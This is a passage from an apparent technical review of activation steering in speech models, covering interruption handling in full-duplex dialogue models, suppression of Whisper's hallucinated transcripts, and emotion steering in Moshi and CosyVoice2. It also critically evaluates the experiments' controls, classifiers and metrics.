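Chang and colleagues use layer 23 and α = 5.5 for PersonaPlex and Moshi, so the three strengths are 5.5, 3.7 and 1.8. The vector isn't rescaled, so α measures the push in multiples of the distance between the two means. In the first frame, an activation that starts at the generative mean lands 4.5 times that distance beyond the perceptive mean. This is a very large push, since the accent vector already changed the speaker's identity at twice the distance between its own means. But it lasts only a quarter of a second, whereas the accent vector acted on every frame. Raon needs a push of only 1.2 times the distance, at layer 26.

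### Does the model catch the interruption?

To test the vector, Chang and colleagues wrote 100 short questions whose answers depend on the first word, such as "Banana is a red fruit, right?" The questions cover 50 subjects, each with one true and one false description. Each question arrives while the model is answering something else. A speech recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model judges whether it is correct and whether it names the subject.

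| Model | Condition | Correct answer | Names the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | no interruption | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| PersonaPlex | interruption | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| PersonaPlex | interruption, steered | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Moshi | no interruption | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Moshi | interruption | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Moshi | interruption, steered | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Raon | no interruption | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Raon | interruption | 0.03 | 0.16 |
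| Raon | interruption, steered | 0.17 | 0.24 |

In PersonaPlex and Moshi, steering brings recognition of the first word nearly back to the level measured without an interruption. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.05, so these gains are far too large to be chance, though Raon's gain on the same measure could easily be.

The scores for correct answers are harder to interpret. Half the descriptions are true, so a model that always agreed would be right about half the time, and PersonaPlex does no better than that even without an interruption. The judge also gives zero to a reply that stays on the old topic, so the rise from 0.28 to 0.45 may mostly mean that PersonaPlex turned to the new question more often, whether or not it understood it. The first-word score is better evidence because blind agreement can't produce the subject's name. However, a reply such as "Yes, it is" scores zero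 on this measure even if the model heard every word, so the score could rise if steering made the replies wordier without improving hearing.

The PersonaPlex figures of 0.45 and 0.72 are probably somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results from a search on the same benchmark. Chang and colleagues tried a grid of layers and strengths, and layer 23 gave the best results at every strength they tested. They then varied the number of steered frames. One or two frames already helped, three worked best, and scores gradually fell with longer spans. Moshi also improves with the same settings, which makes it less likely that tuning explains the whole effect.

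Chang and colleagues did not test a random vector as a control, so they can't rule out that a push of 5.5 gaps in some other direction would also disrupt the model's current sentence and leave it free to respond to whatever it heard next. They support their explanation with two internal measurements. Perception affinity recovers immediately with steering, but this partly follows from the method, because they used the same score to choose the frames for the vector. The second measurement, attention weight, is more informative. After an interruption, later frames normally give little weight to the first frames of the user's question, and steering raises this weight almost to the level seen without an interruption. The first meaningful word falls around the fifth frame, after the push has ended, so the effect seems to outlast the steering.

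### Better listening is not the same as silence

None of these measurements shows whether the push makes the model fall silent. Chang and colleagues don't report how soon the model stops its old sentence, how long the two voices overlap or how the steered speech sounds. The model can't fall silent permanently, because the scores come from spoken replies, but it might pause before answering or keep talking for a while as it takes in the question. Measuring the loudness of its voice in the second after the push would show which it does.

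The distinction matters because a full-duplex model can listen and speak at once, as people do when they say "uh-huh" during someone else's sentence. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026), Züfle, Polák and colleagues trained a small network to read PersonaPlex's activations and predict when such an acknowledgement should begin. When the predicted probability exceeds an adjustable threshold, the system makes the model produce one. Human raters rated these acknowledgements on par with real ones. The method reads the activations without changing them, but its results show that they contain information about when to speak while the user is still talking. A vector that suppressed all speech during listening would also remove these acknowledgements.

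Chang and colleagues ran two further tests for side effects. One used Full-Duplex Bench, an existing benchmark in which a language model rates replies to interruptions from 1 to 5. PersonaPlex scored 3.34 without steering and 3.41 with it, Moshi 3.45 and 3.36, and Raon 2.41 both times. The standard errors are 0.08 or 0.09, so steering had no measurable effect on the ratings. Many interruptions in this benchmark open with a phrase like "Hold on", which gives the model time to switch before the important words arrive. The perception vector may therefore help only when people interrupt without such a warning.

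The other test added the vector at random moments while the model was answering, as would happen if a slammed door set off the loudness detector. Answer quality fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent. If each trigger had silenced the model for long, even rare ones should have cut answers short. The gradual decline suggests that each trigger had a milder effect, but we can't tell from the quality score alone whether that effect was a brief gap or a garbled word.

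### Changing one score instead of the activations

A simpler way to make Moshi talk more is to lower the score of its padding token, which appears in its running text wherever the model has no new piece of text to write, including when it is silent. Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, subtracted a constant b from this score before the model chose its next token. This divides the odds of padding by eᵇ. If padding has a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), b = 1 lowers it to 77% (3.3 to 1), and b = 2 lowers it to 55%.

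Riera and colleagues connected two copies of Moshi to play an agent and a customer arranging a medical appointment. They generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, with three levels of bias, several levels of noise on the line, and both the standard model and a fine-tuned version. Lowering the padding score made the copies speak earlier. It also made their activations less alike, as measured by comparing the overall pattern in each set. Probes that used a copy's own activations became worse at predicting when it would finish a stretch of speech. The researchers suggest that the altered choices made the conversation less predictable.

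The paper doesn't report how much more the copies said or how they sounded, so this experiment doesn't show the bias's drawbacks either. Spoken English needs only three or four text tokens a second, so roughly 70% of Moshi's frames contain padding even during fluent speech. A strong bias would therefore probably push words closer together within a sentence as well as shorten the silence between turns, and the audio might not keep up with the text.

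Researchers can calculate the bias's direct effect in advance, which they can't do for a vector at layer 23. But the bias directly changes only what Moshi writes next, not how it processes the user's voice, so it offers no obvious remedy for state inertia. Raising the padding score should make Moshi quieter, though Riera and colleagues tested only lowering it.

### Speech recognisers that transcribe noise

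Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, often writes fluent sentences for recordings of traffic, music or silence. Its encoder turns the sound into activations, and its decoder writes the text. Whisper also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, but this estimate is often too low.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Whisper small from misclassifying non-speech audio as speech. They sorted clips without speech into those that the model misclassified and those that it classified correctly, then computed the difference between the two groups' mean encoder activations after layer 8. Because both groups consist of noise, the resulting vector captures what leads Whisper to misclassify some noises as speech, not the difference between speech and silence.

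The vector was scaled to length 1. At a strength of 3, a vector from the MUSAN collection reduced the share of noise clips mistaken for speech from 33% to 20% on MUSAN, from 27% to 15% on FSD50K, and from 51% to 32% on WHAM. WER on real speech barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.3%. At a strength of 0.5, the share of noise clips mistaken for speech fell by only two to four percentage points.

The same recipe applied to WHAM gave a vector that, at a strength of 3, slightly increased false detections, from 33% to 36% on MUSAN and from 51% to 57% on WHAM. This comparison partly makes up for the missing random-vector control, since it shows that not every push of the same length reduces false detections. It also shows that whether the vector works can depend on which noises a researcher chooses.

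The researchers reduced false detections further with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Changing the 100 features most closely linked to false detections lowered the false detection rate to between 9% and 14%, with a WER of 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the change almost eliminated false detections, but it raised WER to 98.4%, so Whisper could no longer transcribe speech.

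A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) by Aparin, Popov and colleagues, added a larger model and Chinese speech. Its rates are higher because it used a broader definition of a false detection, which counts a clip if Whisper is confident in its transcript. The table gives selected results. The vector's strength, measured in multiples of the gap between the two means, is 8 in Whisper small and 2 in large-v3.

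| Model | Intervention | Noise taken for speech | WER, clean English | Character error rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| small | vector, layer 12 | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| small | vector, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 5.0% | 62.4% |
| small | features, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| small | features, layer 1 | 0.9% | 124.0% | 750.8% |
| large-v3 | none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
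| large-v3 | vector, layer 32 | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| large-v3 | features, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

Steering with the plain vector at the last layer barely reduces false detections in either model. Steering three layers reduces them more, but nearly triples the errors on Chinese. Steering with the autoencoder's features reduces them much further with small losses in English, but harms performance on Chinese even more. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the harm to the autoencoder, which was probably not trained on Chinese speech.

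A push that raises Whisper's estimate that there is no speech doesn't necessarily stop it from writing words. With the push at layer 1, Whisper rejects almost all noise, but its WER on English speech is 124%. An empty transcript would score 100%, so Whisper must be writing words that nobody said.

### A direction between real speech and noise

*AED Hallucinations*, an undated blog post about an unnamed recogniser, does use a direction between speech and non-speech. Its author trained a probe on 900 clips of each kind and steered the encoder's layer 2 along the probe's direction. The push was largest, at 3.2 gaps, for clips that looked most like noise, and shrank to zero for clips that looked like speech:

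α = −3.2(1 − t)

Here t is 0 at the non-speech mean and 1 at the speech mean, and the minus sign means a push away from speech.

Without steering, about 35 of 100 new noise clips produced text, mostly fragments such as "Oh," or "Thank you." Steering eliminated the text for 18 of them. It changed the output for only one of 100 speech clips, but this is weak evidence that the direction is safe for speech, because the formula barely steers speech clips.

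When the author then reversed the sign, five clips that had been silent produced text, some of which looped. One transcript repeated "I'm" more than a hundred times. The opposite effects suggest that the direction influences whether the decoder writes anything, although the experiment had no random-vector control and most of the silent clips apparently stayed silent. This is the best available example of a speech direction turning output on and off, but the output is a transcript, which the decoder can leave empty without having to produce the sound of a pause.

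### Silence in the input of an audio-language model

Audio-language models often answer from the wording of a question and make little use of the sound. To counter this, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, run each question twice, once with its recording and once with silence of the same length. They subtract the activations for silence from those for the recording at the last position of the prompt to estimate what the recording adds. They then add a multiple of this difference to the final activation before the model answers.

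This vector is computed separately for each question rather than averaged over many examples. It works much like classifier-free guidance in MusicGen, but exaggerates the effect of the recording instead of the prompt.

Glazer and colleagues take the difference only from the layers that contain the 20 attention heads whose attention to the audio best predicts a correct answer. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.3% in Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 69.4% in R1-AQA, a related model. Using 20 random heads to choose the layers raised accuracy by only 2.2 and 2.0 percentage points. They chose the steering strength on separate questions, which makes these figures more trustworthy than the best result of a search on the test set. Accuracy fell again at high strengths.

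The random heads control for the choice of layers, but the experiment did not include a random direction. Still, it supports a narrow conclusion, similar to the one about interruptions, that pushing away from silence in the input can make a model use its input more. The experiment provides no evidence about silence in the output, because the model only chooses one of four answers.

### What to expect from a generator

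Steering an autoregressive speech generator from its mean activation over speaking frames towards its mean over pauses could produce silence that sustains itself. Each silent frame becomes input for the next. At 80 milliseconds a frame, an ordinary half-second pause contains about six silent frames in a row, so the model has learned that silence usually follows silence. It might therefore stay quiet after the steering stops, though nobody has yet measured this.

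The PersonaPlex results are evidence against a strong version of this prediction. The model still answered despite three frames of heavy steering towards a state in which it is mostly silent. But the user was asking a question, which gave the model a cue to speak. A fair test would keep the user's side silent, stop the steering after a few frames and measure how long the generator takes to resume speaking.

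The choice of pauses would also matter, because a vector that mixes pauses at the end of an utterance with pauses in the middle of a sentence might make the model finish early instead of waiting. Steering toward speech could fill pauses with extra syllables, as the looping transcripts suggest, or contribute to utterances that fail to end. Flow-matching and diffusion models don't feed finished frames back in as input, so silence should spread less easily from steered frames to others, although attention still connects the frames.

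The usual scores would describe such an experiment poorly, and an emotion classifier might even score silence as sadness. The share of silent frames and the time until speech resumes would be more informative, particularly when compared with the results for a random vector of equal norm. Without that comparison, a vector could appear to represent silence when any vector of that size would silence the generator.

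## Why does a vector for one emotion sometimes produce another?

A vector for anger captures the average difference between angry and neutral speech. Much of that difference also applies to happy and surprised speech, because all three are livelier than neutral speech. If this shared part dominates, the vector mostly makes speech livelier, and the model may produce happy speech instead of angry speech.

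The main evidence is *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, an October 2026 preprint by Pulak Kuli, who steered Moshi towards four emotions. The sadness vector worked and the happiness vector mostly worked. The vectors for anger and surprise produced speech that a classifier rated as happy more than as angry or surprised.

### Four emotions in Moshi

Kuli took 800 recordings per emotion from ESD, a collection of ten English speakers who each use an angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voice. Moshi normally generates its own audio and text, so the code replaced its audio tokens with those of a recording and its text with the transcript. Moshi then processed the recording as if it were its own speech. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations for an emotion and for neutral speech, with activations averaged over the last few frames of each clip.

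During generation, the code adds the vector at layers 0, 8 and 24, on every frame from the start of speech:

h′ = h + α × (1 − layer/31) × r × v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, and r is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With α = 0.30, the length of the added vector is 30% of r at layer 0, 22% at layer 8 and 7% at layer 24. Kuli chose these settings using separate sentences, where a higher α damaged the words faster than it improved the emotion.

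The experiment tested Moshi in two settings. With forced text, it spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so only the delivery could change. In free dialogue, it was given an emotional recording and generated its own reply, 250 times per vector. The classifier emotion2vec scored the resulting speech, and the percentages are relative to its scores for real recordings of the same emotion.

| Vector | Score, forced text | Share of real speech's score | Strongest other emotion | WER, forced text | Share of real speech's score, free dialogue | WER, free dialogue |
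|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 24.3% | – | 10.7% |
| anger | 0.177 | 25% | happiness (0.328) | 32.2% | 26% | 13.5% |
| happiness | 0.481 | 76% | surprise (0.276) | 61.8% | 52% | 20.2% |
| sadness | 0.650 | 145% | happiness (0.037) | 51.4% | 70% | 23.5% |
| surprise | 0.136 | 30% | happiness (0.463) | 71.5% | 31% | 35.6% |

The anger vector raised the anger score, which was only 0.001 without steering, but it raised happiness by nearly as much, from 0.163 to 0.328. About a third of the probability went to labels the paper doesn't list, presumably including fear and disgust. The same ranking appears in the first 1.2 seconds of the clips, so the confusion doesn't come from speech deteriorating towards the end.

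The WER is high even without steering, partly because Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi that fits on a laptop's graphics card. The anger vector raised it by 8 percentage points and the surprise vector by 47. The lower rates in free dialogue are not comparable because the reference there is Moshi's own generated text.

Steering with four random vectors of the same length gave happiness scores between 0.159 and 0.237, compared with 0.181 for the same sentences without steering. The word error rate was between 21.3% and 28.7%, compared with 24.7% without steering. The drift towards happiness is therefore specific to the emotion vectors.

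### Silence that scores as sadness

Emotion2vec tends to label silence as sad, so a vector that merely made Moshi quiet would appear to make it sound sad. Kuli therefore scored emotion only in clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound.

With forced text, this rule removed 8.1% of the unsteered clips but at most 1.4% of the steered ones, because steering made the speech longer. In free dialogue, where Moshi often says little, it removed 58% to 71% of the replies, leaving only 72 to 105 per condition.

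The rule doesn't catch pauses inside longer clips. Speech steered towards sadness averaged 3.6 seconds of voiced sound, compared with 2.0 without steering. Slow delivery with long gaps could still have raised its score.

Kuli also didn't apply the filter to the real recordings used for comparison. Real sad speech scored 0.448 in those recordings, but 0.720 in another set that did pass the filter. Steered sadness reaches 90% of the second score, so it may appear to exceed real sadness only because of the recordings it was compared with. Against the filtered set, steered anger and surprise would reach 22% and 23% of the real scores, which leaves the main finding unchanged.

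### Vectors that point almost the same way

Whether a cosine of 0.60 between two emotion vectors is high depends on how similar two vectors for the same emotion are when computed from different speakers. Kuli split the ten speakers into two halves and computed every vector once from each half. At layer 24, the two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while an anger vector from one half and a surprise vector from the other had a cosine of 0.60. Changing only the speakers thus altered the vector almost as much as changing both the speakers and the emotion.

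Happiness vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other and 0.59 with surprise vectors. Sadness was more distinct, since sadness vectors were 0.58 more similar to each other than to the vectors for any other emotion.

The activations do contain information that distinguishes the emotions. At layer 24, a probe told angry, happy and surprised speech apart with 68% accuracy on speakers it had not trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. The probe learns by comparing the emotions with one another, whereas each steering vector compares one emotion with neutral speech. Any difference from neutral speech that all three emotions share can therefore dominate every vector, even though it doesn't help the probe. Subtracting the activations for happy speech from those for angry speech would remove much of this shared difference, but Kuli doesn't test such a vector.

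Comparing vectors in this way requires no generated audio, so researchers could do it before steering. It extends an idea from text models, where Braun found that steering is more reliable when the individual examples of a behaviour point in similar directions. Steering is also often unreliable in text models, and in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), it moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt.

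In Moshi, however, the cosines predict only that happiness, anger and surprise will be hard to separate, not which one the steered speech will express. The happiness vector overlaps with surprise about as much as the anger vector does, yet it reaches 76% of the real score.

Two other measurements suggest why vectors for other emotions sometimes produce happiness. Without steering, Moshi already scores 0.163 for happiness and almost zero for anger and surprise. Moshi's codec also preserves happiness best. When Kuli converted real recordings into the model's output tokens and back into sound, the recordings kept 85% of their happiness score, 77% of their surprise and 65% of their sadness, but only 40% of their anger. The largest share of the lost anger, a little under half, became neutral.

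The anger vector's result rises from 25% to 56% when measured against these reconstructed recordings. The surprise vector's result stays at 30%, so the codec can't explain its failure.

### What the three emotions have in common

The most obvious explanation is that the two emotions are similar in arousal, which is how activated a speaker sounds. Psychologists distinguish arousal from valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is. Anger and happiness differ in valence, but both are high in arousal, as is surprise. In EmoSteer-TTS, steering towards any of the three raised the pitch, while steering towards sadness lowered it.

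Sound conveys arousal more clearly than valence. Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026) trained small networks to predict how listeners had rated short clips of everyday speech in *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, networks that used only the sound reached 0.69 for arousal and 0.21 for valence. Networks that used only the transcript reached 0.20 for arousal and 0.27 for valence. The best prediction of valence, at 0.43, combined sound and words with the listeners' arousal ratings.

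Older work also reports this confusion. *Improved Frame Level Features and SVM Supervectors Approach* (2014) describes a recogniser that mistook happy speech for angry speech, and attributes the error to the high arousal of both.

Text models seem to arrange emotions differently. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that their emotion vectors differ mainly along an axis that follows valence, correlating at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings. An anger vector computed from text might therefore differ more from a happiness vector, though it might not affect the voice at all.

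None of this proves that the shared direction in Moshi is arousal. Kuli doesn't report the pitch or loudness of the steered speech, and no listener rated it.

### Removing the shared part

If the shared part of the two vectors causes the confusion, subtracting some of it should help, but subtracting all of it is too much. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first for arousal and the second for valence. If the anger vector were (4, −1) and the happiness vector were (4, 1), their cosine similarity would be 0.88.

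Removing the first number completely leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), which are exact opposites. But the code scales every vector back to a fixed length before using it. Scaled back to its original length, the anger vector becomes (0, −4.1), a strong push towards unpleasantness without any energy, which doesn't sound like anger. Removing half of the first number gives (2, −1), or (3.7, −1.8) at the original length. This keeps most of the energy and nearly doubles the part that distinguishes anger from happiness.

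Kuli estimated the real shared direction s as the first principal component of the four emotion vectors, and kept a fraction β of each vector's component along it:

v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v · s)s

At layer 24, the vectors for anger, happiness and surprise have cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with s, so the shared part makes up about 80% to 90% of their squared length. The sadness vector's cosine with s is 0.245 in absolute value, so the shared part makes up 6% of its squared length. The table shows the scores on 240 sentences.

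| Share kept (β) | Anger vector: anger | Anger vector: happiness | Anger vector: WER | Surprise vector: surprise | Surprise vector: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.334 | 32.2% | 0.139 | 77.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.162 | 22.6% | 0.044 | 82.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.081 | 15.3% | 0.043 | 84.1% |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 23.0% | 0.031 | 79.1% |

Removing half of the shared part made anger score higher than happiness and brought the word error rate slightly below its unsteered level of 24.7%, but anger still reached only 40% of the real score. Removing all of the shared part lowered the anger score to 0.016. Kuli describes this as below the unsteered rate, but unsteered speech scored only 0.001 for anger in the main experiment, so a small effect remained.

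The happiness vector also became more specific to happiness. At β = 0.25, the happiness score rose slightly, from 0.503 to 0.534, while the next-highest emotion score fell from 0.279 to 0.092.

Surprise got worse at every step. Perhaps adding a constant vector can't reproduce the features that distinguish surprise because they unfold over time, as a jump in pitch does. The study doesn't test this, and Kuli doesn't explain the failure.

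Kuli treats sadness as a control because its score barely moved during these changes. This control is weak because subtracting the shared component hardly changes the sadness vector. Rotating the anger vector by the same angle in an unrelated direction would better test whether the shared component matters.

### Can the classifier hear the difference?

Every emotion score in the Moshi experiment comes from emotion2vec, which was trained on human speech. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, tested how well it recognizes emotion in synthetic speech. Human annotators first removed synthetic clips in which they couldn't clearly hear the intended emotion.

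A version of emotion2vec fine-tuned on human recordings recognised 99.6% of the emotions in TESS, a set of acted recordings, but only 15.3% in synthetic speech with the same sentences. For surprise, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.6%. Emotion2vec was also trained on comparatively little speech expressing surprise.

The problem arises mainly when a model predicts the speech tokens. In a test with CosyVoice2, accuracy stayed at about 84% when the synthesiser used tokens from the real recording, but dropped to roughly 30% when the language model predicted them. Kuli's comparisons with real and reconstructed recordings don't correct for this, because both kinds of recording contain real speech, while steered Moshi predicts its own tokens.

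Some of the speech that emotion2vec labelled happy might therefore sound surprised or angry to a person. The overlap between the vectors is stronger evidence, since the cosines are computed directly from the activations, without emotion2vec. The percentages in the main table should be checked with a listening test, and so far they cover only one model and one collection of recordings.

### Emotion tied to a speaker

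A vector can also mix an emotion with traits of the voices used to compute it. In Moshi, the cosine similarity between vectors for different emotions was about a third lower when the vectors came from different speakers. Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity. But fixed traits of a voice should mostly cancel when the neutral average is subtracted, because the same people recorded the neutral clips. The vectors more likely retain each speaker's own way of sounding angry or happy. Two vectors from the same speakers also share one neutral average, which makes them more alike.

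*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, a workshop paper from July 2026, examines this entanglement in the two stages of CosyVoice2. It builds on *CoCoEmo*, in which several of the same researchers steered only the language model. The newer paper found that emotion probes were less accurate on new speakers, by 8 percentage points in the language model and 32 points in the flow-matching stage, averaged over all layers. The loss was probably larger in the flow-matching stage because that stage, unlike the language model, receives a description of the speaker's voice and must produce speech in that voice.

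The researchers also estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a given point. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbouring activations grows with distance from that point. Doubling the distance doubles that number along a line but quadruples it on a flat surface.

They computed this number for each emotion separately and for all emotions together. In the language model, pooling the emotions raised it by 0.84 on average, which suggests that different emotions use partly different directions. In the flow-matching stage, pooling lowered it by 1.48, which suggests that the emotions share the same directions. Both changes are small compared with totals of about 28 and 13. Two stages are also too few to show that dimensionality determines how well steering works.

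The researchers suggest removing speaker directions from the flow-matching vectors, but have not tried it. Kuli also cites sparse autoencoder work that found emotion spread over several features, which would be another reason to doubt that a single vector can isolate it.

### Mixing emotions on purpose

Overlap is a nuisance when the goal is one emotion, but people often express several at once. Wang and colleagues form a mixture by adding the vectors in proportion:

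v(mix) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The proportions of the emotion vectors in a mixture add up to 1. If two of three raters called a recording happy and the third called it sad, the mixture uses two thirds of the happiness vector and one third of the sadness vector. Steering with this mixture should make neutral speech resemble that recording.

The two papers measure success by rank correlation and hit rate. The rank correlation compares the ranking of emotions by how much their probabilities rose with their ranking by raters' votes. The hit rate is the share of clips in which the raters' main emotion gained the most probability. The table shows results for CosyVoice2 on 772 recordings from CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech.

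| Method | Rank correlation | Hit rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction naming the emotions | 0.111 | 69.4% | 0.853 |
| Instruction with percentages | 0.104 | 68.8% | 0.851 |
| Flow-matching steering, α = 0.5 | −0.013 | 65.9% | 0.867 |
| Flow-matching steering, α = 2 | 0.193 | 71.7% | 0.807 |
| Language-model steering, α = 5 | 0.209 | 72.4% | 0.870 |
| Steering both stages, α = 2 | 0.176 | 71.1% | 0.808 |
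| Instruction naming the emotions plus language-model steering, α = 5 | 0.319 | 76.0% | 0.846 |

The hit rates overstate how well steering controls the proportions of emotions. The weakest flow-matching setting had a hit rate of 65.9%, even though its rank correlation was about zero. Language-model steering at α = 5 improves on that hit rate by less than seven points. Steering follows the proportions better than either written instruction does, but with a correlation of about 0.2, it leaves most of the ordering uncontrolled.

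The advantage of the language model is also smaller than it appears in the table. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations that was not used to make any of the vectors, flow-matching steering at α = 1.5 had nearly the same rank correlation as the language model (0.216 compared with 0.215) and the same hit rate (75.5%). The language model preserved the voice better, with a speaker similarity of 0.890 compared with 0.869. The July paper reports flow-matching results only for α = 1 and α = 2, which were worse on both measures of the mixture.

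Adding a written instruction to the steering improved the mixture but reduced listeners' naturalness rating to 3.00, from 4.11 without any control. Combining steering with the built-in control for emotion proportions in IndexTTS2, another hybrid model, worked better. On CREMA-D, the rank correlation reached 0.399, compared with 0.236 for the built-in control alone, and naturalness was 4.16, compared with 3.82 without any control. Speaker similarity fell from 0.864 to 0.836.

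Raters may disagree about a recording because it is ambiguous or weakly acted, even if none of them hears two emotions in it. Wang and colleagues asked listeners only about naturalness, so nobody has confirmed that the steered speech conveys a mixture. Adding overlapping vectors could also strengthen what they share and cancel what distinguishes them. In the simplified example, averaging anger (4, −1) and happiness (4, 1) gives (4, 0), which is as energetic as either emotion but neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A listener might hear that as plain excitement. Neither paper reports the cosines between its emotion vectors, which would show how often such cancellation is likely to happen.

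## Can steering fail even where the model represents the attribute?

A steering vector may fail to control an attribute even when a probe shows that the model's activations contain information about it. The most complete published failure in speech is in *What is written in the activations* (August 2026), a non-peer-reviewed project report by LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets and models. The report's probes detected emotion and voice quality in a speech model's activations, but its steering vectors destroyed the speech at every strength tested.

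The team has since withdrawn part of that conclusion. *The Voice-Acting Actor* (Schuhmann, 2026) calls it a false negative, because even the weakest steering in the experiment was too strong and much weaker steering did raise the emotion scores. The results at high strength still stand. The experiment also shows how automatic scores can make a failure look like a success.

### What the probes could read

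The model, MOSS Voice-Acting, performs a script according to written stage directions in English or German. Its main transformer has 36 layers and produces one activation of 2,560 numbers for each 80-millisecond frame. A small second transformer turns that activation into 12 codec tokens.

Schuhmann (2026), in *Directing a speech model*, reports that the model controls timing well, with a median error of 0.08 seconds in clip length, but not emotional intensity. When asked for an emotion with an intensity between the 90th and 98th percentiles of the training corpus, it produces one at roughly the 34th. Four training methods barely changed this. The team therefore wanted to know whether the activations represent intensity at all, and whether steering could raise it without more training.

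To find out, they ran real recordings through the model as if they were its own output, as Kuli did with Moshi. They averaged the activations over the last fifth of each clip, up to eight seconds, and trained probes on these averages. The probes predicted scores that other networks had given the same recordings.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in a score that a probe predicts. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. The main probe is a small neural network, and the linear probe has its own best layer.

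| Score to predict | Best layer | R² | R², linear probe | R² from speaker, language and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 voice qualities, such as pace and timbre | 12 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Genuineness (sounds real, not acted) | 23 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| How well laughs and sighs blend into speech | 22 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 40 emotions | 20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The probes' training data did not include the test voices. Removing the emotion from the written prompt lowered R² by at most 0.015, so the probes were detecting emotion in the spoken performance rather than in the instruction. They predict emotion less accurately than voice quality, with R² for single emotions ranging from 0.18 to 0.67. But a linear probe predicts emotion almost as well as a neural network does, so strongly nonlinear encoding of emotion can't explain why linear steering fails.

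Some of this information fades before the model uses it. In the final activation, which goes to the second transformer, the R² for emotion was 0.26, 39% lower than at layer 20. A later, larger probe study found a smaller drop, from 0.47 to 0.34. Neither result proves that the loss limits intensity, because the second transformer may be able to use emotion information that a probe can't read.

The probes also used only activations from real recordings. They show that emotion can be decoded while the model processes recorded speech, but LAION warns that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it generates speech itself.

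### Every push destroyed the words

For each emotion, the team subtracted the mean activation for the lowest-scoring 1% of clips from the mean for the highest-scoring 1%. From each group, they kept at most the 2,000 clips with the best quality scores, because the most emotional recordings tended to sound less genuine. Without this step, a vector meant to capture emotional intensity might have mostly captured poor recording quality.

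During generation, they added the vector on every frame:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

As in Kuli's formula, v̂ has length 1. The strength α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of ‖h‖, the length of the current activation h. If v̂ is at right angles to h, α = 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees and, because the method doesn't renormalise, makes it 12% longer.

The full grid had 27 conditions and 393 clip records, each covering four generated samples. Most conditions had 12 records, one for each combination of six emotions and two languages, and the unsteered condition had 84. The table shows steering at layer 20, where the probes detected emotion best. The length error is the difference from the duration specified in the script, and the emotion score is a percentile, with 1 the highest.

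| α | WER | Length error | Emotion score | WER, random vector | Emotion score, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.4% | 9.5 s | 0.40 | – | – |
| −1 | 107.6% | 2.6 s | 0.48 | – | – |
| −0.5 | 106.2% | 0.7 s | 0.40 | – | – |
| 0 | 9.4% | 0.0 s | 0.46 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 113.9% | 0.3 s | 0.42 | 94.9% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 108.2% | 1.3 s | 0.36 | 206.5% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 7.7 s | 0.39 | 99.6% | 0.34 |

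At α = 0.5, the word error rate had already risen from 9.4% to 113.9%, and the emotion score had fallen slightly. The emotion score was highest in the sweep at α = −1, which steers away from the emotion, so the score probably doesn't measure anything useful on broken speech. In an early trial on eight clips, α = 1 seemed to raise the emotion score and a random vector seemed to raise it even more, but both lowered it in the full grid.

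LAION takes the random-vector results as evidence that the emotion vectors are more than noise, because at α = 1 the random vector produced about twice their word error rate. At α = 0.5, though, the random vector did less harm than the emotion vectors. Neither comparison means much, because at these strengths both kinds of vector made the speech too unintelligible to show a difference between them.

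Steering at other points in the model didn't help. At α = 1, the team tried layer 6, the final layer, combinations of two to five layers, and the vector inside the second transformer from which the codec tokens are predicted. Word error rates ranged from 86% to 115%. Steering inside the second transformer gave the lowest rate, but the speech was still unusable.

### Perfect scores for unintelligible audio

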